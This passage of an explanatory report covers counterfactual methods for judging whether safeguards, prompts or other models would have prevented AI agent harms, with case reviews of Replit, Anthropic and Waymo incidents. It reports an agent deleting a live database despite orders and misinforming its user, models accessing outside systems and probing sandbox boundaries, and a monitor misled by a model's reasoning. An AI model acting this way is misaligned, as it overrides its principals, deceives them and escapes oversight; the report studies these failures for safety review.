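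Suppose the simulation vaccinates person 1 and this prevents the infection. The program no longer draws an incubation period for person 1, so person 2 gets the second random number instead of the third. Person 2 may then fall ill, or avoid an infection, even though nothing in the simulated disease connects the two people. A placebo could also change person 2's outcome if the program used a random number to check whether the placebo had worked.

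An agent's reruns have the same weakness. If the software replays exactly, a shared seed gives both policies the same events up to the first deviation. After that, a request for confirmation may use up the random number that made a connection time out in the original run. The timeout then disappears or moves to another step for reasons unrelated to the rule. Sharing a seed therefore amounts to assuming that chance affects two events in the same way whenever they come at the same place in the sequence, which is implausible for servers or engineers.

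Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, so that "person 2's infection" always gets the same number. Someone still has to decide which events count as the same. In their example, a patient has an appointment with one health worker in the original simulation and with an equally infectious colleague in the alternative. If the label identifies the appointment, the patient's result stays the same, but if it identifies the two people, the new pair needs a new draw.

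Reviewers face this choice too. Suppose a connection to the test database timed out at step 6, and under a different prompt the agent would have tried to connect at step 8 instead. That attempt would probably also have timed out if the server was overloaded all evening, but it would probably have succeeded if the cause was a fault lasting half a second. Some events, such as the engineer's reply to a request that was never sent, have no counterpart in the original run, so reviewers have to sample them afresh.

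None of this affects harm rates, because each policy still gets properly random numbers. Matching the numbers correctly can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed to compare rates. In some applications, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) needed less than a tenth as many for the same precision, as reported in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*.

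### Arguing from the mechanism

The best way to justify a noise model is to explain how the alternative policy would have affected the run. The one third and the 80% both come from a model with only two variables, the policy and the harm. But reviewers also know that the confirmation rule does nothing until the agent tries to delete something.

If the agent doesn't know about the rule, and the production delete command was the first one in the log that the rule would have caught, there is no reason to redraw the agent's earlier mistakes, and only the engineer's reply is new. If two in three requests to the engineer still led to a deletion, the probability of necessity would be one third, as in the reruns from the delete command.

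Watson and Beckers's approach gives the same answer once the model includes the agent's attempt to delete the database. That attempt is a cause of the harm, so the two-variable model was incomplete and the 80% figure did not apply. The margin condition also fails, because the deletion is impossible in runs where the agent never attempts it. A reviewer who assumed a margin of 6% would have reported a range of 50% to 91%, which excludes the right answer.

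The argument for monotonicity weakens if the rule can catch something harmless first, such as a legitimate deletion in the test database, and a refusal then sends the agent towards production. If a share *n* of all runs end in a deletion that only the rule brought about, then

PN = (*p* − *q* + *n*) / *p*

With harm rates of 30% and 20%, the probability reaches one half if this happens in just five runs out of 100.

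Reviewers can look for such runs among their reruns. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 reruns with the rule end in a deletion, and in 180 of them, the first command the rule caught was the one that deleted the production database. Those 180 would have ended in a deletion without the rule too, because nothing would have differed up to that command. The rule could have caused at most the other 20 deletions, so the probability of necessity for harmful runs from this saved state is between 33% and 40%. If the stand-in for the engineer is realistic, the rule probably would not have saved the database.

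A mechanism like this rarely supports the claim that a different model would have prevented the deletion. Two models can make different mistakes for different reasons, so we can't assume that the safer one fails only where the other does. But they read the same instructions and use the same confusingly named servers, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. The reviewer therefore has no good argument for a single probability that the other model would have prevented the deletion.

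### Signs that the verdict came first

In a dispute over the database, the company's expert would be tempted to assume monotonicity, and the customers' expert to assume independent noise. Either expert can make that assumption honestly, so the other side should ask when and why the expert chose it. An expert who chose a noise model after seeing the harm rates, or who used a different one for a similar safeguard in an earlier case, needs to explain the choice.

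Small decisions that move the answer across a threshold deserve the same suspicion. In the database case, a margin of 5% puts the lower end of the range at about 48%, and a margin of 6% puts it just above 50%. An expert who reports only the result for 6% should be able to explain what rules out 5%. The same applies to splitting harmless runs into categories before using Gumbel-max.

It is also a bad sign if the only arguments for a noise model are that it is popular, easy to compute or gives stable estimates, since none of these bears on what the engineer would have done. To test the choice, reviewers can apply the same noise model to a change that hardly matters, such as a rule that lowers the deletion rate from 30% to 29.9%. If the noise model implies that this rule would probably have saved the database too, its result for the confirmation rule is little evidence that confirmation would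 have made a difference.

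## Bounding the answer across noise models

Reviewers who can't defend any single noise model can report the lowest and highest answers across all admissible models. A noise model is admissible if it reproduces the measured rates and satisfies every assumption the reviewers are willing to make. With no added assumptions, the range for the confirmation rule is one third to one. In a run with many steps, reviewers have to combine the ranges for each step, and the result depends on how the steps are connected.

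### Ranges over several steps

Suppose the agent deleted three production databases in one run, and each deletion has the usual probability of 30% under the actual policy and 20% under the confirmation rule. For each database, the probability that the rule would have saved it lies between one third and one. Suppose also that the customers needed all three databases, so the rule would have protected them only if it saved all three. If the chance events at each step are independent, the probability that it would have done so lies between (1/3)³, or about 0.04, and 1.

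If each database held a full copy of the same data, saving any one of them would have been enough. The lower end is then 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70, so the rule would probably have prevented the loss.

| Chance events at the three steps | All three databases needed | Any one database enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% to 100% | 70% to 100% |
| Possibly linked | 0% to 100% | 33% to 100% |

Independence is often a bad assumption for an agent's run. In the earlier example, the engineer is busy half the time. If a busy spell lasts for the whole run and the rule never causes a deletion, the rule saves nothing on a busy night and saves each database with probability two thirds on a free night. The probability that at least one copy survives is then ½ × (1 − (1/3)³), or 48%. This is far below the 70% that reviewers would have reported as the minimum, and it reverses the verdict.

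### Listing every response pattern

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates such ranges for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. A Markov decision process has a fixed list of states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

They build on *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021), which replaces the unknown noise with a list of deterministic response patterns. Each pattern specifies the next state for every combination of state and action. One pattern is drawn at random at each step, so a noise model is a set of probabilities for the patterns. With one starting state, two policies and two outcomes, there are four patterns, which are the four types of run from the coin example.

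To find the range, a computer searches over all pattern probabilities that reproduce the measured rates, looking for the smallest and largest values of

P(outcome under the alternative | observed outcome) = (total probability of patterns that give both) / (probability of the observed outcome)

This is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve easily when it is small. But the number of patterns is the number of states raised to the power of the number of states times the number of actions. A four-by-four grid with four possible moves has 16⁶⁴ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷.

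Lally and colleagues proved that the search is unnecessary if no hidden cause links the steps. The answer then depends only on the probabilities for the observed step and for its alternative. Let *p* be the probability of the observed outcome under the actual policy, and *a* the probability of the outcome of interest under the alternative. With no further assumptions, the limits are

max(0, (*a* − (1 − *p*)) / *p*)  and  min(1, *a* / *p*)

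In the database case, the observed outcome is a deletion, so *p* is 0.30. The outcome of interest is survival under the rule, so *a* is 0.80. The lower limit is (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.30, or one third, and the upper limit is one. These limits match Tian and Pearl's range.

### Adding two assumptions

Such ranges can be too wide to use, as Lally and colleagues show with a three-state, one-action model. From state 0, the system moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. From state 1, it moves to states 0 and 2 with probabilities of 40% and 60%. In the observed step, the system went from state 0 to state 1. The question is where it would have gone if it had started that step in state 1.

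| | To state 0 | To state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run from state 1 | 40% | 60% |
| No assumptions | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Stability | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 35% | 65% |
| Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 40% | 60% |

They object to the Gumbel-max answer because they see no reason why state 2 should become more likely when the system could have moved there from state 0 but didn't. Their remedy, counterfactual monotonicity, requires the outcome that occurred to be at least as likely in the counterfactual as in a fresh run of the alternative. Any other outcome that was possible in the observed step must be no more likely than in a fresh run. In the example, neither state 0 nor state 2 can exceed its ordinary probability, and those probabilities add up to 100%, so each must equal its ordinary probability. This single answer depends on the monotonicity assumption,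 since stability alone leaves the range at 0% to 100%.

Counterfactual monotonicity requires that, under the confirmation rule, a run that ended in a deletion would be at least as likely to end in one as a fresh run. Fresh runs under the rule end in a deletion 20% of the time, so the rule would have saved the database with a probability of at most 80%. Despite its name, the condition allows the rule to cause some deletions.

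| Assumptions | Probability that the rule would have saved the database |
|---|---|
| None | 33% to 100% |
| Stability for the observed outcome | 33% to 100% |
| The same, with counterfactual monotonicity | 33% to 80% |
| Stability for every possible outcome | 33% |

The upper limit of 80% is also the answer when the two policies have independent noise. With two outcomes, counterfactual monotonicity therefore excludes only noise models in which the two policies tend to fail in different runs. This exclusion is reasonable for the confirmation rule, because the agent reads the same confusing server names either way. It is harder to defend when one AI model is replaced with another. If one model deletes the database mainly when the test server is slow, and another mainly when it is fast, a deletion by the first is evidence that the second would have left the database alone. Lally and colleagues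 accept that the assumption won't suit every case and give separate formulas that don't use it.

### Two versions of stability

Stability has no effect in one row of the table and determines the answer in another because Lally and colleagues apply it only to the outcome that occurred. After a deletion, it rules out a switch to any outcome whose probability has not risen relative to that of a deletion. Under the confirmation rule, the probability of a harmless ending has risen, so stability rules nothing out.

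Haugh and Singal apply stability to every outcome that could have occurred. The rule makes harmless endings more common and deletions rarer, so stability implies that a run that ended harmlessly under the actual policy would not have ended in a deletion under the rule. The rule therefore never causes a deletion, so the probability of necessity is exactly one third.

The stronger version fits the idea behind stability better, because if chance works in a stable way, it should do so whatever happened in the run under review. Reviewers who accept the stronger version can still report the wider range, but it includes answers they have already ruled out. If reviewers write only that they "assumed stability", readers can't tell whether the answer should be one third or anything from one third to one.

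The exact answer of one third also depends on counting only two outcomes. Suppose the reviewers again split the harmless runs into those that finish the task and those that end waiting for an answer. The rule reduces finished runs by a larger factor than deletions, so a deletion becomes more likely relative to finishing. Stability therefore allows a run that finished the task to end in a deletion under the rule, and the range is again between one third and one. With counterfactual monotonicity and the weaker version of stability, the range is 33% to 80% whether the reviewers count two outcomes or three. In this example, that range is less sensitive to labelling than the Gumbel-max answer.

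In the researchers' tests, the assumptions narrowed the ranges only slightly. One test environment, GridWorld, is a four-by-four grid with a goal in one corner and a fatal square near the centre. When the agent moved in its chosen direction only 40% of the time, the average width of the ranges was 0.65 with no assumptions, 0.64 with stability and 0.55 with both assumptions. When moves succeeded 90% of the time, the widths were 0.100, 0.098 and 0.082. The environment's predictability affected the widths much more than either assumption did. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) reports that stability and ordinary monotonicity can often make bounds much tighter. Ordinary monotonicity is a stronger assumption than the counterfactual kind in the database case, which may explain part of the difference.

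### From single steps to a whole run

Lally and colleagues bound the result of a whole run by calculating a range for the probability of every possible step and working backwards from the end. For each state, they choose the probabilities within the ranges that lead to the worst expected result from there on. Repeating this back to the first step gives the lower limit for the run, and choosing the best probabilities instead gives the upper limit. They prove that every valid combination of probabilities within the ranges belongs to some admissible noise model, so the limits are no wider than the assumptions require.

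A small difference at each step can add up over a run and change the outcome. If the customers needed all three databases, assuming counterfactual monotonicity lowers the upper limit from 100% to 0.8³, or 51%. If they also needed a fourth, the limit would be 41%, and the customers would lose the lawsuit because of that assumption.

Haugh and Singal allow for states that nobody observed. In their example, an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's breast scans, she dies of breast cancer, and a court asks for the probability that the scans would have saved her. Nobody knows when the cancer began, so Haugh and Singal sample many possible histories of the disease that fit her records, then search for the noise models that give the lowest and highest probabilities of survival. They assume the same noise model in every period, whereas Lally and colleagues allow a different one at each step.

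The model has seven health states and seven possible observations. The full search would involve more than 10⁴¹ unknowns, but excluding impossible combinations reduced this to 16,124. Solving a run of ten periods then took about two hours on average.

The researchers compare two patients. One dies with undiagnosed cancer. The other dies one period after diagnosis, despite treatment under which the chance of death in any one period is only about 1%. Such an unlikely death suggests an aggressive cancer, so earlier scans would probably have helped the second patient less than the first, whichever noise model is right. A calculation that used only average survival rates would not show this difference.

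Neither stability nor monotonicity raised the lower limit for the first patient. The same is true in the database case, because the noise model that gives one third already satisfies all of these assumptions. These assumptions can therefore help the company argue that the rule would not have saved the database, but they can't help the customers prove that it would have.

### When the rates are estimates

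Reviewers usually estimate rates from a limited number of reruns. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to estimated rates. The extended method replaces each estimated rate with an interval wide enough that all the intervals contain the true rates at once with a chosen confidence, such as 90%. It then calculates limits that hold for every set of rates within the intervals and every admissible noise model. If the assumptions are correct, these limits contain all the true counterfactual probabilities with at least the chosen confidence.

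In the database case, 293 reruns per policy with observed deletion rates of 30% and 20% would give a range of about 0% to 85%, even with both assumptions. The lower limit is zero because the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, so the method can't rule out that the rule makes deletions more common. A direct test of the difference between the rates would be less conservative. With a hundred times as many reruns, the range would be about 30% to 81%.

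The researchers measured the effect of extra data in the version of GridWorld where 90% of moves succeed. They took 100 runs by a mediocre policy and bounded the total reward the best policy would have earned in each. The average of the true counterfactual rewards should equal the best policy's ordinary expected reward of 333.

| Simulated runs used to estimate the rates | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
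|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact rates | 249 | 387 |

All four ranges contain the correct value. More data moves the limits towards 249 and 387, and the remaining gap comes from the unknown noise model.

### How many actions had to change

The October paper also gives a way to find the smallest number of the agent's actions that would have had to be different for the run to go well, which matters for repairs. Lally and colleagues set a target for the total reward, then look for a policy that changes at most *k* of the recorded actions and still meets the target on average under the worst admissible noise model. They start with *k* at zero and raise it until such a policy exists.

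How many actions would have had to change depends on the target outcome. In one GridWorld run, the agent moved into the fatal square. When its second move was changed to go back towards the start, it avoided that square in most counterfactual runs but never reached the goal. With two changes allowed, it reached the goal in more than 60% of counterfactual runs. A reviewer who reports that "one action" would have prevented a failure therefore needs to say what counts as success.

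Lally and colleagues ask only that the changes work on average under every admissible model, so they don't need the full causal model that a finding of actual cause requires.

They compared their policies with ones that assumed Gumbel-max and scored both by average total reward under the worst admissible noise model. The rates came from 100,000 simulated runs.

| Environment | Best possible | Their method | Gumbel-max |
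|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 90% of moves succeed | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, 40% of moves succeed | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft, avoiding a collision | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Gumbel-max also often underestimated how many actions had to change, particularly in Aircraft and the more predictable GridWorld. A reviewer who relied on it might report that changing one action would have been enough when a guarantee required changing two.

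The scoring favours their method, which they designed to do well in the worst case. Gumbel-max could still do better under the true noise model, and in the earlier paper it did better on average across sampled noise models when applied to one disastrous run in the sepsis simulator. But reviewers who can't rule out the worst noise models shouldn't report a repair as sufficient if it fails under them.

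### Agents without a short list of states

In all of these tests, the researchers could list every state and action. A language-model agent's state includes its whole context, which hardly ever repeats exactly, and its actions can be any text. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that even a numbered menu doesn't solve the problem. In their example, an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 is to face it. A method that treats "option 2" as the same action in both scenes would infer from the agent's caution with the bear that it would have confronted the lion.

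One approach is to assign each action to a broader category, such as cautious or bold, and carry over only the category. The categories must reflect both the action and its context. Too few categories hide important differences, while too many make the results hard to interpret. In one experiment, researchers altered GPT-2 XL, a small older model, to write about women instead of men, and asked how 250 biographies would have read. When they reused the noise for each token, the most likely profession changed in 40% of cases, compared with 4% when they carried over the profession instead.

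That result shows that the method preserves the category its users choose, but not which biography the model would have written. In a review, the verdict could depend on the choice of category. Suppose the alternative policy is a prompt that names the two databases more clearly. If the category is "issues a delete command", the recorded deletion makes another delete command more likely under the new prompt, even though that command might correctly target the test database. Pona and colleagues' method also gives a single distribution of answers, so it does not replace a range across noise models.

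To apply Lally and colleagues' formulas to the deletion, reviewers would have to reduce the run to a few states, such as "working in the test database", "connected to production", "waiting for an answer" and "production deleted". This assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and the policy. An agent connected to production may believe it is in the test database, or it may know where it is and be looking for a password. These agents have very different chances of deleting data. If reviewers assign them the same state, the difference becomes a hidden cause that can last for several steps, and the resulting range can exclude the truth, as it did with the busy engineer.

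Reviewers can check a label by rerunning the agent from several saved states that share it. They should split the label if the deletion rates clearly differ between those states. Each split creates more rates to estimate from the same number of reruns, so the confidence intervals widen. Lally and colleagues found this effect in their larger environments even with 100,000 simulated runs, far more than most companies could afford with a real agent.

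The October method also assumes that reviewers know which states can follow which. After a refusal, a coding agent might write its own deletion script or find another password, and no list made beforehand is sure to include everything the agent might try.

The method therefore works best for the last few steps before the harm, where software records the facts that matter: which server the agent was connected to, whether it sent a request and how the engineer answered. If reviewers asked about a different model, or a prompt that applies from the start of the task, the states would have to summarise everything the agent had read and written. Reviewers would then have little basis for claiming that the resulting range contains the true answer.

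## Counterfactual claims in published incident reviews

Autonomous systems from Replit, Anthropic and Waymo have each caused harm, and each incident led to public claims about what would have happened under another policy. The evidence is much stronger for claims about what an agent could reach than for claims about how another agent or a person would have behaved.

### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been using the agent to build an app. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and the agent ignored explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

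Replit had kept development work and live data in a single database. Within days of the deletion, it began giving each app a separate database for each. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the purpose was "to prevent this categorically", which is a prediction about future runs. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* makes a claim about this specific run, that the separation would have prevented the deletion "entirely".

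Both claims rest on a description of how the new system works, and neither is backed by reruns. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin had not posted the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders could not have reconstructed the run. The lack of reruns hardly matters for SaaStr's claim, because if the agent cannot reach the live database, *q* is zero and the probability of necessity is 100%, whatever else would have changed during more than a hundred hours of work.

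The claim depends on which database would have held the records. Even with two databases, the agent could have wiped the one used for development. If Lemkin had entered the executives' details there and never published the app, separating the databases would not have saved the records. SaaStr describes the records as live business data, although The Stack thought "production" was a grand word for a quickly built pet project. If the records belonged to a published app, the claim is identified.

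Even then, *q* may be slightly above zero. The new system keeps the agent out of live data "by default", and according to Replit's *Development and production*, later development changes "don't directly modify live data". A destructive change could presumably still reach live data if the user published it without noticing, but that is unlikely here because Lemkin had ordered a code freeze and had no reason to publish anything.

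SaaStr was much less confident about changes to the agent's behaviour. Replit gave the agent access to its internal documentation because the agent had wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. SaaStr wrote that this "might prevent" such misinformation, and a reviewer would need to rerun the agent to make a stronger claim. But the log is enough to show that telling the agent to leave things alone didn't work, since SaaStr had warned it eleven times in capital letters.

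Lemkin eventually recovered the data. If a review defined the outcome as permanent loss, the separation would have had no harm to prevent.

### Network isolation in Anthropic's security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The incidents involved seven runs and four models. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open.

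Anthropic believes that the incidents "would not have occurred" if the environments had been isolated as intended. This run-specific claim covers each of the seven runs. The evidence is that the models used an open connection and did not have to break through any barrier. Closing the connection would have blocked that route, but the models would have kept looking for a way to complete the exercise. The claim therefore also assumes that none of them would have broken out of a sealed environment.

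That assumption is reasonable but not trivial. OpenAI had disclosed in July that some of its models escaped an isolated test environment. In Anthropic's own simulated tests, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying of the four incidents, tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs where it could not otherwise finish the task. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a scan of recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model actually broke out of the company's sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources.

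Escapes must also be rare compared with the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports incidents in only six of 141,006 runs, or about four in 100,000. If models escaped from sealed environments in one run in 100,000, the lower limit on the probability of necessity would be about 76%. Counting from the step where a model first used the connection would give a much higher incident rate, so the same escape rate would barely matter, although models that had persisted that far might also be more likely to escape. The claim is close to identified, and most of the remaining doubt is about the strength of the sandbox.

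The claim is weaker as advice for the future. Isolation was already the plan, and it failed because nobody noticed that the connection was open, so telling partners to isolate their environments would repeat a policy that had not worked. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on this single layer of defence, and now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

### Safeguards tested on the transcripts

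In July, Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on its released models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". It had deliberately switched them off for the exercises. By September it had tested several safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents, and some of the results were more conclusive than others.

The classifiers that guard against misuse for cyberattacks flagged every transcript within the first 7,000 tokens, and a single flag ends the session. Because the sessions would have ended before any harm, the logs are enough to show that the classifiers would have prevented the incidents. But the classifiers were probably reacting to the exercise's instructions, which asked for an attack, so they would also have ended harmless exercises of the same kind. The finding is therefore of little use, since cancelling the tests would have prevented the incidents too.

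Claude Code's auto mode instead refuses individual actions and lets the agent try something else, like the retry gates that Zhao and colleagues studied. Anthropic found that auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7% of an unreleased research model's. Because the run would have diverged from the transcript at the first refusal, these percentages are not probabilities of preventing the harm.

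Anthropic therefore reran some continuations from the point of refusal. Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was refused again. Anthropic expects auto mode would have prevented the harm in the Opus 4.7 case, but it calls the reruns limited and gives no rates, so the claim remains unsettled.

A review can also overrate a monitor by assuming it would have correctly interpreted the activity it monitored. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

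### Would another model have held back?

The research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was a real company. In July, Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but it needed more tests to be confident. Anthropic later reran the model from that point, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

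Whether the model would have stopped over a longer period depends on how strongly its decisions are correlated. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 300 actions 82% of the time. If the decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth, but longer reruns could help answer this.

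The company also took the transcripts of three incidents, cut them off just before the harmful actions, and sampled one turn from each of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The table shows roughly how often each model went ahead. The last column applies the probability-of-necessity formula to those rates.

| Transcript | Original model went ahead (*p*) | Newer model | Newer model went ahead (*q*) | Probability that the newer model would have held back when the original went ahead |
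|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 77% | Opus 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 77% | Mythos 5.1 | 15% | 81% to 100% |
| Research model | Nearly 100% | Opus 5 | Nearly 100% | Near 0% |
| Research model | Nearly 100% | Mythos 5.1 | 25% | About 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 83% | Opus 5 | 52% | 37% to 58% |
| Opus 4.7 | 83% | Mythos 5.1 | 18% | 78% to 99% |

Mythos 5.1 would probably have held back at each of these steps. Whether Opus 5 would have depends on the incident. But a model that held back for one turn could still go ahead on the next, so the incident might have happened anyway. The newer models were also continuing a history that another model had written. If they had worked on the task from the start, they might never have reached that point, or might have reached it with different reasoning. Anthropic gives both reasons for not treating these rates as reliable forecasts, and claims only that the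 newer models appear less likely to misbehave in such circumstances.

In its simulated tests, each model worked from the beginning. In 150 runs of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. For a run where Mythos 5 caused harm, the formula gives a 62% to 84% probability that Opus 5 would have avoided it, and 60% to 82% for Mythos 5.1. Both ranges are above 50%, so in the simulation either newer model would more likely than not have avoided the harm, under any noise model.

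We can't apply the simulation result to the real incident. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all the harm rates. The newer models also did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Nobody knows how often they would have drawn the same conclusion on the real internet, and repeating the original run there would put other organisations at risk. Reviewers therefore can't tell whether a newer model would have prevented the incident, mainly because they lack the two harm rates for the real situation.

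### Instructions that fade

Anthropic has better evidence on whether different instructions would have helped. In July, Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have accessed the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The later experiments tested a related question by inserting a reminder of the scope shortly before Mythos 5 took harmful actions.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
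|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Because the model never stopped without a reminder, *p* is close to 100% and the probability of necessity is close to the stopping rate. A reminder immediately before the action would probably have stopped the model at that point, but one three turns earlier probably would not have. This doesn't settle the claim about the prompt. Mythos 5 first reached the internet about 30 actions into its run, so an instruction at the start would have been much further back, but the model would not yet have been committed to a harmful plan. Anthropic would have to rerun the task from the start with the clearer prompt to find out.

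Opus 4.7's behavior changed more when it was told that it lacked permission. It acted against the real target in 69% of reruns with nothing changed, in 23% when the target's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator forbade it. The probability that the notice would have prevented the action is between 67% and 100%. The formula gives 100% for the operator's note. However, the percentages Anthropic reports are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If so, zero out of 48 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, which would reduce the lower limit to about 91%.

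Outsiders may be able to check some of these results. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate all four incidents.

### Waymo's attentive driver

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed the road quickly from behind a tall SUV. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the US transport accident investigator's preliminary account, she reported minor injuries and did not need to be taken to hospital.

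Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. This is a run-specific claim, but it defends the agent by implying that the alternative would have caused more harm. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

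This kind of reconstruction keeps the child's recorded movements but replaces the car's response with a modelled driver's. Analysts have to specify when the driver could first have seen the child, how long the driver would take to react, and how hard the driver would brake. They can then calculate the speed at contact.

A rough calculation shows that small differences in reaction time can change the impact speed substantially. Suppose the moment of contact is fixed and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 0.2 seconds, and slowing to 6 mph takes about 0.7 seconds, so braking half a second sooner would account for the difference between Waymo's two figures. A person who reacted 0.2 seconds later than the modelled driver would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph, and one who reacted 0.2 seconds earlier would have hit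 her at about 11 mph.

Attentive drivers easily differ by that much, so the answer is a distribution of impact speeds across drivers. An average of 14 mph could mean that nearly everyone would have hit her at about that speed, or that half would have done so at 11 mph and half at 17. The phrase "a fully attentive human driver" makes the distribution sound like a finding about one event. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported the figure in almost the same words.

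The choice of noise model matters less here than it did for the confirmation rule. No human was driving, so there was no original reaction to carry over, and it is right to sample a new one. Cameras on the car and at the school recorded the scene, and researchers can measure how quickly people react. If Waymo's model showed that 99% of attentive drivers would have hit the girl at more than 6 mph, the claim would be nearly settled for drivers who were already going 17 mph when she appeared.

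That starting speed is the weakest part of the comparison. The collision happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A cautious person might have been driving more slowly, and someone doing 12 mph could not have hit the girl at 14 mph, however late they braked. Other people would have driven faster than 17 mph. The claim therefore covers only what happened after the child appeared, and it leaves open whether a careful person driving the whole street would have hit her.

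Federal investigators had not answered that question in their early findings. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January. NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March, confirms the speed of 17 mph but gives neither an impact speed nor a comparison with a human driver. NTSB had not determined the probable cause by then.

### Removing access and changing behaviour

Reviewers can make a firm claim about what would have happened if an agent had lacked certain access, because they don't have to know how the rest of the run would have gone. They only have to confirm that no course of action open to the agent would have led to the harm. They can do this by inspecting permissions and connections, even when the prompts are private or the model is no longer available. If the alternative changes the agent's behaviour rather than its access, reviewers need harm rates for both the original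 and alternative policies in a situation close enough to the original.

The difference is one of degree, because some instructions work almost as well as a barrier. When *p* is 30%, the lower limit on the probability of necessity reaches 95% once *q* falls to 1.5%. To show that an instruction lowers *q* that far, reviewers would need about 200 reruns, none of them harmful. They would also have to trust that the reruns resembled the real run, which was the main difficulty with Anthropic's simulations.

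Some safeguards, such as the confirmation rule, look like barriers but leave the decision to a person. A claim about what such a safeguard would have prevented is therefore a claim about how that person would have behaved. Replit's separate databases could become this kind of safeguard if users routinely published the agent's changes without checking them.

A firm counterfactual claim can still make a poor recommendation. Keeping the robotaxi off the street would certainly have prevented this collision, but the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school. Without it, that passenger might have arrived in a car with a human driver, who could also have encountered the girl as she ran into the road.

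## What a review should record and report

The records a company chooses to keep before an incident largely determine what reviewers can establish afterward. Anthropic could rerun parts of its incidents because it had kept the transcripts and still operated the models. Outsiders could not do the same for the SaaStr deletion because Lemkin had not posted the prompts or the full sequence of events.

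### Records to keep in advance

Each kind of record makes a different claim testable.

| Record | Claim that reviewers can test with it |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent read at each step, including the system prompt | At which step a different rule would first have changed the run |
| Every tool call and its result | Whether a restored copy matches the original system |
| The time of each harm | Whether a rule that ended the run at a given step would have prevented the harm |
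| Permissions, passwords and network connections | Whether the agent could have caused the harm at all with less access |
| Model version, sampling settings and serving setup | Whether a rerun uses the same policy as the original run |
| Random states of the sampler and the environment | Whether a rerun repeats the original run exactly |
| Saved states | How often harm follows under a rule that lets the agent carry on |
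| Each approval request, with the answer and the time taken | How a person would probably have answered a request that the agent never sent |

Most of these records are text and cost little to store. The serving setup is harder to record because a customer of a hosted model sees only what the provider discloses. Zhao and colleagues want companies to log it anyway, because batching can change a model's output.

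In the database case, the answer for the original run depends heavily on how attentive the engineer was. A company might record only that somebody clicked "approve", which doesn't show this. Response times would help reviewers judge attentiveness, because an engineer who approved a forty-line request after two seconds had not read it. A record of what else the engineer was handling at the time would also help.

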